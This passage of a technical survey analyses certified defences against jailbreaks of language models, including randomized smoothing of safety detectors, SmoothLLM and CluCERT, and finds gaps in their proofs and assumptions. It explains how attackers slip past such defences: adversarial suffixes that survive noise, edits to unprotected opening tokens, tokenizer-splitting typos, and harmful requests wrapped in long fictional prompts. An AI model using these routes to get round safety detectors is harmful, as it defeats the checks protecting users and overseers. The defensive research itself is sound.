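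The ceiling explains the results better. No radius can exceed 7 at β = 0.25, so an average of 6.84 over 50 prompts means that at least 42 reached 7. At β = 0.1, at least 44 of the 50 reached the masking ceiling of 4. Loss of information does seem to limit the single requests, for which the lower noise rate gives larger radii. With two repetitions, the higher rate gives larger radii under both kinds of noise.

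If the ceiling is the cause, more noise should help with repeated prompts. At β = 0.5, the ceiling with a million copies is 14, and a prompt with K = 15 could reach a radius of 13 under masking. Chen and colleagues didn't test this on repeated prompts, and the real detector might lose accuracy at that rate.

The Bayesian Bound of 7.96 is above the ceiling because Chen and colleagues calculated it for replacement noise with an exactly known clean score. For K = 15, that score is within a billionth of 1, but a million flagged copies can only show that it is within about five millionths. They report that the certificate for replacement noise stays within 0.82 to 1.34 tokens of the Bayesian Bound, and conclude that the knapsack solver contributes little to the gap. But the Bayesian Bound and the certificate both assume the same worst-case function, so comparing them can't show how much that assumption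 lowers both.

The figure of 14.60 is uncertain too. The annotators multiplied K by the number of repetitions instead of studying the repeated prompts. This assumes the attacker has to remove the harm from every repetition separately. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues say that adding the four tokens "Do not answer this" can reasonably make a harmful request benign. An attacker could overwrite four tokens of the last repetition with the same words. If people then judged the whole prompt harmless, its meaning would survive at most three arbitrary edits, and a certificate for seven would force the detector to flag harmless texts.

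### Why masking can't guarantee more than β^d

A defender can measure more than the clean score, such as how often the base model is right when a particular word is hidden. But for masking noise, there is a limit to what any measurement on the clean text can achieve.

For any base model f, let f* be a model that gives the same output as f on every masked copy of the clean text and outputs 0 on every copy that shows one of the attacker's words. Masked copies of the clean text never show the attacker's words, so no experiment on them can distinguish f from f*, whatever the masking rate or number of samples. After d edits, f* can be right only when the noise hides all d edited positions, so its attacked score is at most β^d.

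The ordinary bound is p_A − (1 − β^d), so further measurements can raise it by at most 1 − p_A, to β^d. This increase can matter when the threshold τ is low. With β = 0.25, τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ and a clean score of 0.99, the ordinary certificate covers three edits. Further measurements could extend it to up to seven, depending on which copies the model gets wrong.

To use this extra information, the defender measures the base model's average output on copies that hide a given set of d positions and mask the others at the usual rate. If the average is s, the score after edits at those positions is at least β^d × s. The attacker chooses the positions, so the certificate has to use the set with the lowest s. A 15-token prompt has only 455 sets of three positions, and running the model on all 32,768 masked copies gives the exact s for each set.

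The β^d limit still applies to yes-or-no models, because they too can fail on every copy that shows an attacker's word. The 0-1 knapsack improves on the fractional bound by at most the value of a single copy.

### RanMASK's correction term

RanMASK uses the same kind of information. Let B be the probability that the base model is right on a masked copy of the clean text that shows at least one edited position, and let Δ be the probability that a copy shows one. Copies that show an edited position contribute B × Δ to the clean score. The rest of the score comes from copies that hide all the edits, and it survives the attack. Zeng and colleagues therefore prove that

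attacked score ≥ p_A − B × Δ.

Setting B = 1 gives the ordinary bound, so a smaller B gives a better one. This is consistent with black-box tightness, because B is a second piece of information about the model.

The proof holds when B is computed for the positions the attacker actually edits. A certificate has to cover every choice of positions, so it needs the largest B. Zeng and colleagues instead average B over randomly chosen sets of positions. They find almost no difference between this average and the clean score on AG-News and SST-2, and use the clean score in place of B from then on.

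The average of B over random sets of positions equals the clean score for every model, masking rate and number of edits. RanMASK always keeps the same number of words, so a random set of positions is equally likely to overlap with any masked copy. Averaging over the sets therefore gives every copy the same weight, as the clean score does. The small differences in the experiment were sampling noise and are not evidence about the largest B.

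Suppose the only positive word in a ten-word review is "love". RanMASK keeps two words in each copy, so "love" is visible in 20% of copies. If the classifier is always right on those copies and right 60% of the time on the rest, its clean score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

| Value used for B | Bound after one edit | Majority vote certified? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score, 0.68 | 0.68 − 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.544 | Yes |
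| True value for "love", 1 | 0.68 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.48 | No |

If the attacker changes "love" to "hate" and the classifier is wrong whenever its input contains "hate", the attacked score is exactly 0.48, so the first certificate is false. Zeng and colleagues use a sentence with "love" as its only positive word to explain why heavy masking fails on SST-2, but they don't apply the point to their estimate of B.

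The approximation requires p_A × (1 − Δ) > 0.5, whereas the ordinary bound requires p_A − Δ > 0.5. For a 40-word text with four words kept and a clean score p_A of 0.8, the ordinary bound certifies three edits and the approximation four. The two agree when p_A is close to 1.

*MaskPure* (2024) also sets B approximately equal to the clean score. It reports a median radius of one word on AG-News with 10% of the words masked. Even the approximate formula rules this out, because one edit would lower a perfect clean score to about 0.1. The cause may be the same counting error as in RanMASK's printed algorithm. *RobustMask* (2025), which certifies the ranking of search results, also averages over random positions and replaces B with the smoothed score.

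### Measuring other texts or assuming more about the model

Chen and colleagues propose adding the smoothed scores of other reference texts to the knapsack problem. In the earlier example with three noisy copies, a clean score of 0.7 guaranteed only 0.3 after the attack. Suppose the defender also tests a second text, which produces the three copies with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and measures a score of 0.8. If a, b and c are the model's outputs on the three copies, the problem is now to

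minimise 0.1a + 0.3b + 0.6c, subject to 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c = 0.7 and 0.2a + 0.2b + 0.6c = 0.8.

The solution is a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, which guarantees 0.7. The function that gave the old bound would score only 0.33 on the second text, so the new measurement rules it out.

The greedy rule no longer solves such a problem in general, because each copy now has a separate weight for each reference text. Chen and colleagues leave efficient methods to future work. Choosing the reference texts is also difficult. Under masking noise, a reference text gives information about copies that show "sern" only if it contains "sern" in the same position. For a 20-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000, covering every one-token substitution would mean testing all 999,980 attacked texts, the exhaustive search that certificates are supposed to avoid.

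Work on images has improved on the one-number bound by taking more measurements, only around the original image. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adds the size of the smoothed score's gradient, which measures how fast the score changes near the image. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) adds the score under a second noise distribution. These measurements can help because Gaussian noise can turn the original image into any noisy copy of the attacked image.

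Replacement noise has this property too, but the relevant copies are rare. With β = 0.25 and 50,257 tokens, a given wrong token appears in a given position about five times in a million copies, so the defender would learn very little about how the model responds to that token.

Known structure in the model can also rule out some worst-case functions. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* does this for models whose answer stays the same when the input is rotated. If the data's norm is large compared with the noise, the tight certificate improves on the black-box one only for attacks that resemble rotations.

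A Lipschitz assumption is more general. Suppose that changing one visible token changes the base model's output by at most L, and apply the same random mask to the clean and the attacked text. On average, the two copies differ in d × (1 − β) visible positions, so

attacked score ≥ p_A − L × d × (1 − β).

With L = 0.2, β = 0.25, three edits and a clean score of 0.99, this guarantees 0.54, far above the β^d limit of 0.016. But the defender would have to prove the value of L for every token in the vocabulary, which for a transformer raises the same difficulties as certifying a model from its weights.

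A small L may also be undesirable. If a yes-or-no model has an L below 1, no single substitution can change its answer, so it must give the same answer to every text of the same length. A model with graded scores can have an L below 1, but with L = 0.2 its score needs at least five substitutions to fall from 1 to 0, even when changing one word makes the request harmless.

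## When real edits do not match the certified ones

A certificate counts edits in the unit to which the defender adds noise, such as words, characters or tokens. Attackers type characters, but language models process tokens, so an edit that looks small to a person and seems to be covered by a certificate can fall outside it.

### One changed character, three tokens

GPT-2's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the same size as in Chen and colleagues' experiments. It splits "you've seen them a million times" into seven tokens: "you", "'ve", "seen", "them", "a", "million" and "times". (In mid-sentence, a token usually includes the space before the word.) If someone types "s3en" instead of "seen", the word becomes "s", "3" and "en", because the tokenizer never puts letters and digits in the same token. The phrase then has nine tokens.

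The Hamming distance between sequences of seven and nine tokens is undefined, so a certificate for token substitutions gives no guarantee here, however large its radius. Padding the shorter sequence doesn't help, because the words after "s3en" all move two places and seven of the nine positions differ. The edit distance is 3, from one substitution and two insertions.

The table shows how several kinds of certificate count four small changes to the word "seen" in this line.

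| New text | Word substitutions | Character substitutions | Token substitutions | Word edit distance | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s3en | 1 | 1 | not covered | 1 | 3 |
| se-en | 1 | not covered | not covered | 1 | 3 |
| se en | not covered | not covered | not covered | 2 | 2 |
| heard | 1 | not covered | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Word-level certificates handle typos best. RanMASK and CERT-ED add noise to whole words before the model's own tokenizer runs, so a misspelt word counts as one substitution even if it turns into ten tokens. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues count edits with an "adversary's tokenizer" that is separate from the model's. In their experiments, it splits the text at spaces.

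A certificate for word substitutions does not cover an added space, because the space turns one word into two. A certificate for word edit distance counts adding a space as two edits, and also counts deleting one as two, since that joins two words into one. No single character edit counts as more than two word edits, so a radius of R words covers any R/2 character edits, rounded down. The median radius of 6 that CERT-ED reached on spam emails therefore covers any combination of up to three character edits, as well as any rewriting of up to six words that adds or removes no spaces.

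A certificate that counts word edits holds only if the system builds the model's input from the words alone. If the system keeps the original spacing, an attacker can double a space and change the tokens without changing any words. The certificate would count that as zero edits, although the model's score might change.

Character-level noise covers "s3en" and also a letter typed in place of a space, but a certificate for character substitutions does not cover inserted or deleted letters. Character noise also damages more words than token noise does. At a rate of 0.1, a five-letter word stays intact in 59% of copies, compared with 90% for a one-token word under token noise. Huang and colleagues point out that CERT-ED could delete characters instead of words, which would cover inserted and deleted letters. But a deletion rate of 90% would leave about three of the example line's 32 characters.

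### How many token edits one typo can cause

Deletion noise on tokens gives a certificate for token edit distance. To convert its radius into character edits, the defender needs an upper bound c on the number of token edits that one character edit can cause. A radius of R token edits then covers R/c character edits, rounded down.

The typo "s3en" turns one token into three, so the clean text must lose one token and the attacked text three before they match. With a deletion rate of 0.9 and a clean score of 0.98, the bound for deletion noise guarantees a score of at least 0.71 after this typo. If the typo had left the word as a single token, the guarantee would be 0.88.

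No small c works for every text. In the worst case, GPT-2's tokenizer breaks a word into single bytes, so a typo in a 12-letter word could produce up to 13 tokens, including one for the space. With c = 13, a radius of 6 covers no typos. Real words usually split into far fewer tokens, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

It is better to find the worst case for the specific text, which requires the tokenizer but not the language model. With 95 printable characters, the example line has 6,175 possible single edits: 32 deletions, 3,008 substitutions and 3,135 insertions. Doubling the worst single-edit result isn't safe for two edits, because the first edit can change how the second affects tokenization. The defender has to check about 19 million pairs, which is still feasible for a short text.

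Measurements with random noise can't replace this check. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared replacing random characters with dropping random words. At the same noise rate, character noise caused 4 to 10 times as much token edit distance as word dropping. These figures are averages, but c has to cover the worst typo. They also don't measure the effect of one edit, because at a rate of 10%, character noise hits 41% of five-letter words, while word dropping removes 10%. How much a typo splits a word also depends on the tokenizer, so a value of c found for one model doesn't carry over to another.

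According to *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026), changing a letter's case typically leaves the word as a single token, whereas deleting a letter alters the tokenization. A certificate for token substitutions can therefore cover many case changes, each as one substitution.

An older method avoids the conversion by removing most typos before the text reaches the model. *Robust Encodings* (2020) lets an attacker make one typo in every word, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. The typo can insert, delete or replace a letter, or swap two neighbours. This gives 78 versions of "the", 182 of "movie", 78 of "was" and 390 of "miserable", or 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable". The method maps words and their typos to a much smaller set of codes, and the model reads only the codes. The defender can check every sequence of codes for a sentence. Only 0.009% of the test examples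 had more than 10,000 sequences, and the paper counts those as successful attacks. The guarantee covers a typo in every word, which a radius of a few edits cannot do. It does not cover an added space or a second typo in the same word.

### What the suffix figure counts

A certificate can also restrict where edits may occur. Many attacks on chatbots append a string of tokens to a harmful request, and Chen and colleagues computed separate certificates for these suffix attacks. In the abstract of their October 2025 version, they claimed that GPT-4o with replacement noise was robust against "any possible attack" with an average of 2.02 token substitutions or an average suffix length of 6.41.

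The later revision keeps both the 2.02 and the 6.41 but corrects the claim about suffixes. The revised abstract now attributes the 6.41 to Llama-3-8B, as the October table of suffix results already did. According to the revision, the 6.41 counts token substitutions within a padded region and doesn't certify the length of an arbitrary suffix.

In the revised description, the defender appends 20 repetitions of a padding string to the prompt and adds noise to everything after the first 10 tokens. The table compares the results for Llama-3-8B with those from adding noise to the whole prompt. The last column is the highest radius possible with a million copies and the paper's threshold.

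| Noise rate β | Whole prompt, masking | Whole prompt, replacement | After token 10, masking | After token 10, replacement | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 3.87 | 3.72 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1.44 | 1.06 | 6.57 | 6.41 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 12.35 | 11.47 | 14 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | – |

The suffix radii are close to the ceiling at every noise rate, so they mostly reflect the choice of noise rate and threshold. AdvBench requests are short, and the first 10 tokens probably reveal the harm in most of them. Those tokens appear in every copy, and the detector flags nearly all copies however the noise changes the rest.

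However, the certificate fails if the attacker changes any of the first 10 tokens. The noise never hides them, so the clean and attacked prompts share no noisy copies and the guaranteed score is 0. Someone who writes the whole prompt can reword its opening as easily as its end.

The padding determines whether the certificate covers an actual suffix. Suppose a prompt has 12 tokens and the defender pads it to 32 with one repeated token. A five-token suffix then replaces five padding tokens, which counts as five substitutions, so a radius of 6 covers it. If the padding alternates between two tokens, the suffix also shifts the remaining 15 padding tokens by an odd number of places, and all 20 positions after the prompt can differ. If the defender always appends the same amount of padding, the attacked sequence is longer than the original and the Hamming distance between them is undefined. Erase-and-check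 doesn't have this problem because it removes possible suffixes instead of adding noise.

A suffix certificate must also hold for every shorter suffix, so the certified length is the largest at which suffixes of that length and all shorter ones are safe. Chen and colleagues give the example of a defence that always deletes the last two tokens of a prompt. It removes any two-token suffix, but if the suffix has only one token, it also deletes the last token of the request, which may be the one that mattered.

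Chen and colleagues considered padding the prompt and certifying all of it, which would cover substitutions and suffixes together. They expect the radius to be practically the same as for substitutions alone, because substitutions are much harder to certify than suffixes.

### Why an infinite radius is no reassurance

As β approaches 1, the noise hides or replaces everything after the tenth token, so only the first 10 tokens affect the detector's decision. The radius is then infinite if the detector flags those tokens and 0 if it doesn't. With masking, the formula gives the same result, since β^d is 1 for every d when β is 1.

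The infinite radius is mathematically correct, but the detector no longer reads most of the prompt. If someone puts 10 harmless tokens in front of a harmful request, the detector makes the same decision as it would for a harmless prompt with that opening. It would also keep flagging a harmful request after the added words "Do not answer this" had made it harmless.

Averages hide this problem. When every radius is either 0 or infinite, one infinite radius among 50 prompts makes the average infinite, so the last row of the table could describe a detector that misses the other 49. The share of prompts with a certificate would be more informative.

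When the noise covers the whole prompt, β = 1 gives a radius of 0. The detector then cannot distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, so a threshold low enough to flag one would also flag the other.

### Edits that change the meaning

"I would now recommend this film" and "I would not recommend this film" differ by one character, one word and one token, so every certificate with a radius of at least 1 for substitutions or edit distance in any of these units covers the change. But the first sentence is positive and the second is negative. If a classifier labels the first correctly with a certified radius of 1, the certificate proves that it labels the second incorrectly.

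The argument extends to larger distances. Suppose two texts are d edits apart and have different correct labels, and the classifier gets both right. Making the edits one at a time gives a chain of texts from one to the other. If the two certified radii added up to d or more, some text in the chain would lie within both, and the classifier would have to give it both labels. The radii can therefore add up to at most d − 1, so both must be 0 for the two sentences above, which are one edit apart.

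A large certified radius is an error when it includes a text whose correct label differs from the original's. The Human Bound of Chen and colleagues limits radii for harmful requests for this reason. The certificate alone can't reveal such an error, because the proof uses only the model's scores and the noise. Finding one requires extra information, such as pairs of similar texts known to have different correct labels. If a certificate on one text covers the other, the classifier must be wrong about at least one of them.

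Changing "hack into a corporate network" to "log into a corporate network" makes a harmful request harmless by replacing one token. If a smoothed safety detector flags the first request with a certified radius of at least 1, it also flags the second. Chen and colleagues certified at least one token substitution for about nine tenths of their prompt-detector pairs. For any of these prompts that a single substitution can make harmless, the certificate guarantees a false alarm on the harmless version.

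The appropriate radius depends on the task. A radius of six words may be sensible for a long news article but too large for a one-line film review, whose sentiment can depend on a single word.

The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much a model's representation of a text changes. Tao and colleagues found that removing a content word disturbs the representation more than respelling one does, even when the token edit distance is the same.

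### Paraphrases and prompts with no original

An attacker can keep the meaning and change nearly all the words. "Nothing here is new" expresses much the same complaint as "you've seen them a million times", but the two lines share no words. Their edit distance is 6, so a certificate with a radius of two tokens does not cover the paraphrase.

In the thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) describes a distance that would treat the two lines as close. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Maloyan suggests budgets of 0.05 to 0.2 for paraphrases, but warns that the result depends on the embedding model. Models disagree most in specialised fields. If the embedding model places a harmless text close to a harmful one, a certificate in this distance would require the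 same decision for both. Chen and colleagues also think that future methods may have to measure meaning instead of tokens, but they don't offer such a method.

A long prompt written from scratch may have no original text to measure edits from. A certificate for a one-line harmful request covers only that line and prompts within a few edits of it. If someone embeds the same request in a page of fictional background, the new prompt may be hundreds of edits away. It would then need its own certificate, which is possible only if the detector correctly classifies it as harmful.

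Noise can even make a model refuse fewer of these prompts. Chen and colleagues tested one kind of long, natural-looking attack on the chatbot Vicuna-7B, which refused 66% of the prompts with no defence, 30% with masking noise and 16% with replacement noise. Llama-3-8B's refusals fell less, from 86% to 69% with masking and 73% with replacement. Against five other attacks, Vicuna refused at least 86% of the prompts with either defence. Chen and colleagues say that their guarantees are less effective against long prompts written by people, and they certified none of the best-known ones.

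The same limit applies to instructions hidden in a document that a chatbot reads, since they can be any length. Maloyan proves that the success rate of attacks within a given distance can't exceed the share of inputs where some change within that distance alters the decision. For hidden instructions, which can exceed any set distance, the thesis offers only an empirical model that users have to calibrate on known attacks.

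### A certified detector and an uncertified reply

Most people who worry about attacks on a chatbot care about what it writes, but Chen and colleagues certify only a detector that labels the prompt. They describe three ways to connect a certificate to the safety of the reply.

The first is to certify the detector and refuse every prompt that it flags. If a harmful request has a certificate, the system then refuses every edited version within the radius, apart from a small risk of sampling error. The guarantee doesn't cover the chatbot itself or harmful requests that the detector misses even before any edit. Such misses are likely when the harm is only implied, because the detector is instructed to answer "safe" in unclear cases. Chen and colleagues state that their guarantees don't extend to a whole chatbot system in use.

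The second is to certify the first word of the reply. Many attacks are designed to make the chatbot begin with "sure", since it then tends to continue with the harmful answer. Here the base model's output is the probability that the reply does not begin with "sure", and the threshold is 1 − 1/|V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size. The most likely first token must have a probability of at least 1/|V|, so if "sure" is below that, it can't be the most likely token.

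For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the threshold is 0.99998, which makes a certificate almost impossible. Masking noise can guarantee at most β after one substitution, so it would have to hide at least 99.998% of the prompt's tokens. With replacement noise at β = 0.25, the average probability of "sure" over the noisy copies of the original prompt would have to be below about 1 in 7.6 billion. Even then, the certificate would not rule out a harmful reply that begins with "certainly".

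The third way is to certify the reply itself. The chatbot answers a noisy copy of the prompt, and a judge scores the reply 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. The smoothed score is the probability of a safe reply. If the worst-case score is at least τ, the chatbot gives a safe reply with probability at least τ after any edit within the radius. This is the most general of the three ways because the judge could also check for correct code or mathematics.

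The guarantee is impractical when a user receives one reply to one noisy copy of the prompt, because τ then has to be high. At τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, it ensures only that the reply is safe with a probability of at least 0.0046%, which is worthless. A detector can work with that threshold because it checks many copies and can refuse a prompt after a few flags.

Suppose an operator wants at least 99% of replies to be safe after one token substitution. The masking rate must then be at least 0.99, even if every reply to the original prompt is safe. At that rate, a 20-token prompt loses all its tokens in 82% of copies, leaving the chatbot nothing to answer. Replacement noise can keep β at 0.25, but the clean score must then be at least 0.99999993. Proving this with 99% confidence would take about 69 million replies, all safe.

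Chen and colleagues conclude that certifying replies will require more information about the model than its clean score. SmoothLLM, a defence that compares a chatbot's replies across several noisy copies of a prompt, has a guarantee for replies, but it relies on an added assumption about how attacks behave.

The judge is another weak point, because the certificate covers its verdict, not the actual harm. In their attack tests, Chen and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of ten fixed phrases. A certificate based on that judge would cover a reply that apologises in one of those phrases and then gives the harmful answer.

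## Guarantees that assume how the model or the attack behaves

The smoothing certificates for masking, replacement and deletion noise hold for any base model because they assume the worst about its outputs, but their radius is small. Chen and colleagues certified a GPT-4o detector against an average of 2.02 token substitutions, or 3.84 character substitutions with character-level noise. The strings that attackers append to harmful requests are often about 100 characters long.

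Some defences have guarantees against much larger attacks, but these guarantees assume something about how the model or the attack behaves, for example that small changes to the prompt break the attack. They give the probability that an attack fails if the assumption holds. Even when the proof is correct, that probability can be wrong because the assumption may not hold for the next attack.

### SmoothLLM

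The best-known example comes from Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*. Their defence works in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and replace a share q of the characters in each copy with random ones.
2. Let the chatbot answer every copy.
3. Have a judge, such as a list of refusal phrases or a second model, mark each reply as harmful or harmless.
4. Return a random reply that agrees with the majority. A tie counts as harmless.

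SmoothLLM was developed in response to attacks that append a nonsensical suffix to a harmful request. These suffixes worked on the chatbot Vicuna in 98% of cases and on Llama 2 in 51%. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of the prompt and replaced characters in each at random.

To turn this fragility into a guarantee, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k characters of the suffix have changed and succeeds otherwise. They call this a simplifying assumption.

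The first step of the proof finds α, the probability that a single copy is safe. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which s belong to the suffix, and the noise selects M of the m. It selects exactly i characters of the suffix with probability

C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M).

A selected character stays the same if the random draw returns it, which has a 1% probability with the 100 symbols used here. α is the probability that at least k suffix characters change.

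The formula for α above corrects an error in the paper, which prints C(M, i) in place of C(s, i). With C(M, i), the probabilities don't add up to 1.

The second step uses the fact that the noise is independent for each copy, so the number of safe copies has a binomial distribution. The returned reply is safe if at least half of the copies are:

P(safe reply) = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

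With ten copies and α = 0.8, the vote fails only if six or more copies produce harmful replies, which happens with probability 0.006.

The result is very sensitive to k. In the tests on Llama 2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. With q = 5%, the noise selects eight characters, and the formulas give these probabilities:

| k | One copy is safe | At least five of ten are safe |
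|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.99998 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.988 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

A suffix that survives five changes instead of three defeats the vote 93% of the time instead of 1%. Extra copies help only when α is above 0.5, and below that they make the attack more likely to succeed.

The defender can raise α by changing more characters, but the chatbot then performs worse on ordinary prompts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2 scored 76.7% without the defence and 64.3% with 5% of characters replaced in each of 20 copies of the prompt.

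### What the proof leaves to the premise

A defender who receives a prompt doesn't know whether it contains a suffix, where the suffix begins or what k is, so they can't check the premise on the prompt itself, whereas a clean score comes from the text that the certificate covers. The guarantee also has no radius. It gives a probability for one attacked prompt, assuming the attack is fragile.

The definition of k-unstable covers only changes to the suffix, but SmoothLLM changes characters throughout the prompt, including in the request. The proof treats changes to the request as irrelevant. They may often help the defence by making the request unreadable, but a typo in the one word that reveals the harm could also make the model less likely to refuse.

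One of the paper's experiments contradicts a strict reading of the premise. With two copies and q = 10%, attacks on Vicuna still succeeded 13.9% of the time. An attack can succeed in a two-copy vote only if the judge marks both replies as harmful, so at least 13.9% of single copies must have produced such a reply, even though the noise changes about ten characters in a typical suffix. Some of these replies may have been harmless, since Robey and colleagues found that several judges count a complaint about "unrelated words and symbols" as a successful attack.

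The guarantee doesn't cover a variant that the paper proposes to improve answers to ordinary prompts. This variant answers the original prompt unless the judge marks all N replies as harmful. If the original prompt makes the chatbot comply, the variant returns a harmful reply whether or not all N are marked harmful. The paper nevertheless reports that suffix attacks on this variant succeed at most 2% of the time, so the experiments probably used a different rule from the printed one.

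### Allowing some damaged suffixes to work

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) weaken this premise in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*. They call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if the probability of a harmful reply is at most ε once at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Their definition averages over random changes to the whole prompt, so it also covers typos in the request. When ε is 0, the attack always fails after k or more changes, as in the original premise.

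The new bound for one copy is

α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k suffix characters change).

It counts every copy with fewer than k changes as harmful. In the example with ten copies, suppose the probability of at least k changes is 0.8 and ε is 0.1. Each copy is then safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the vote returns a safe reply with probability at least 0.966. An ε of only 0.1 therefore raises the upper bound on the risk of a harmful reply more than fivefold, from 0.6% to 3.4%.

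The original guarantee makes the defence look better than it is, because it assumes that every damaged suffix fails. Kumarappan and Mehrotra mistakenly describe it as overly conservative. Their own formula is also slightly optimistic, because it counts every selected character as changed, even when the random draw returns the same character. For k = 4 in the table above, it gives 0.784 instead of 0.774 before accounting for ε.

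### Where ε comes from

To estimate ε, Kumarappan and Mehrotra started from 500 harmful prompts and ran two published attacks, GCG and PAIR, on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. GCG searches for a nonsensical suffix, and PAIR has a language model rewrite the request persuasively. They then changed more and more characters at random and measured how often the attacks still worked.

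The success rate fell gradually instead of dropping to zero at some k. For GCG on Llama 2 with single-character replacements, the fitted curve was

success rate after k changes = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The curve first falls below 5% at k = 6, so an operator who accepts ε = 0.05 would use that value. When the noise overwrote a continuous stretch of text instead, the rate was still 9.7% after ten changes.

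In the paper's case study, an operator wants a safe reply with 95% probability. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the noise selects 24. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives each copy a probability of at least 0.929 of being safe. Two copies would meet the target, with a 99.5% probability of a safe reply. With the ten copies the paper suggests, the chance of a harmful reply would be about 2 in 100,000.

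This last figure is hard to believe, because the fitted curve never falls below 1.3%. The binomial formula needs an ε that holds for the particular suffix under attack, but the curve is an average over many suffixes. If 1.3% of the suffixes work however many characters change, a vote can't stop them, and the failure rate is about 600 times the calculated one. (Part of the 1.3% may also come from errors by the judge.)

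The same problem affects the simpler example. Suppose ε is 0.1 because one suffix in ten survives all changes, while the other nine always fail after k changes. The vote then stops 0.9 × 0.994 = 89% of attacks, not 96.6%, and an attacker who has that one suffix succeeds every time.

### Why known attacks don't bind an unknown one

A clean score and ε are both estimated from samples. The defender draws the noisy copies from a known distribution, so a confidence bound on the clean score is valid whatever the attacker does. But ε is measured on attack suffixes, which don't come from a known distribution. An attacker can search for suffixes that survive random changes, and an ε measured on other suffixes doesn't show how many of those exist.

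In the study, the PAIR attack's success rate generally fell more slowly than the GCG attack's and levelled off at a higher value, because a persuasive text keeps its meaning after a few typos. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore tell users to refit the curve for each model and attack. In Robey and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna only from 82% to 47%, and on GPT-4 from 50% to 25%.

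Attacks designed for the defence are a harder test. Robey and colleagues tried one that targeted a simplified, differentiable version of SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary attack. Chen and colleagues later attacked the complete system with a better search and got replies other than refusals for 38% of prompts on Vicuna-7B, 32% on Llama-2-7B and 36% on Llama-3-8B. Their judge only looked for refusal phrases, so some of those replies may have been harmless nonsense. Even so, these rates are far above the earlier figure of under 1%, and a better attack could raise them further.

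### CluCERT: a radius for a filtered text

*CluCERT* (2025) reports certified radii, but these also depend on assumptions about how the model or the attack behaves. A language model first ranks the input's words by importance and keeps a fixed number of them. The masking, filling and grouping steps described earlier then run on this shortened text.

Its first theorem concerns a shortened text of n words, of which each copy leaves s unmasked. If an attacker substitutes at most d words, the smoothed score of any class changes by at most γ × Δ, where

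Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

is the largest probability that a copy shows an edited word, and γ is the largest probability that the prediction then differs. The text is certified if the leading class is ahead by more than 2γΔ.

With γ = 1, this is the ordinary masking bound, so the theorem improves on it only when γ is smaller. But γ is defined as a maximum over all pairs of texts and all choices of visible words. For a deterministic classifier, the prediction either changes or doesn't, so γ is 1 if a single visible edit in any text changes the prediction. The paper instead sets γ approximately equal to the clean score, assuming that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on which words are visible. RanMASK's correction term uses the same approximation, which fails for a review whose sentiment depends on the word "love".

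The proof also requires the filled copies of the original and the attacked text to be identical whenever all the edited words are masked. This holds only if the filling step ignores the masked words, but CluCERT fills the gaps with dictionary synonyms of those words. If the attacker changes "good" to "awful", CluCERT might fill the gap with "great" in one copy and "terrible" in the other, so the copies would differ even though the edited word is masked.

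According to a second theorem, grouping the copies by meaning always enlarges the radius if it raises the leading class's score and lowers every other score by at least some amount. Even under that assumption, the proof doesn't guarantee a larger radius, because it rounds the gain down to a whole number of words, which may be 0.

The average radii for GPT-3.5 were 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG-News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Without the grouping step they were 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05. All of these are numbers of substitutions in the shortened text, which the attacker never edits directly.

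One edit to the original text can change many words of the shortened text. If the model reduces a long review to "slow plot superb acting" and the attacker changes an unimportant word near the beginning to "awful", the shortened text may become "awful slow plot superb", which differs in all four positions. A word that reads like an instruction might change the ranking even more. The paper doesn't bound either effect, so its radii don't cover edits to the original text.

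A filter that deletes every word on a fixed list would avoid this problem, because one substitution in the original text would cause at most one insertion, deletion or substitution in the filtered text. A certificate for edit distance on the filtered text would then cover the same number of substitutions in the original.

### Noise-augmented alignment

The framework of Cheng and colleagues makes fewer assumptions about how the model or the attack behaves, but the error already noted in its main inequality makes the reported radii far too large.

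The method splits a prompt into a fixed template and the user's text. Each copy of the prompt shows the full template but only a random share of the user's text. Before use, the model is trained on partly hidden prompts to recognise a harmful request from fragments. The proof doesn't assume that this training works, but if it fails, the clean score falls and the radius shrinks.

The proof assumes that the attacker can't alter the template. An operator can enforce this assumption, for instance by removing template markers from the user's text, but can't enforce an assumption about fragile suffixes. The paper also describes its attacker as inserting and deleting tokens, but the proof compares texts position by position and covers only substitutions.

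With the correct condition, the guarantee covers substitutions in the user's original text up to the radius. The table compares the median radius reported for Llama-3-8B with the largest radius that a perfect clean score could give. The last column is accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Share of tokens shown | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
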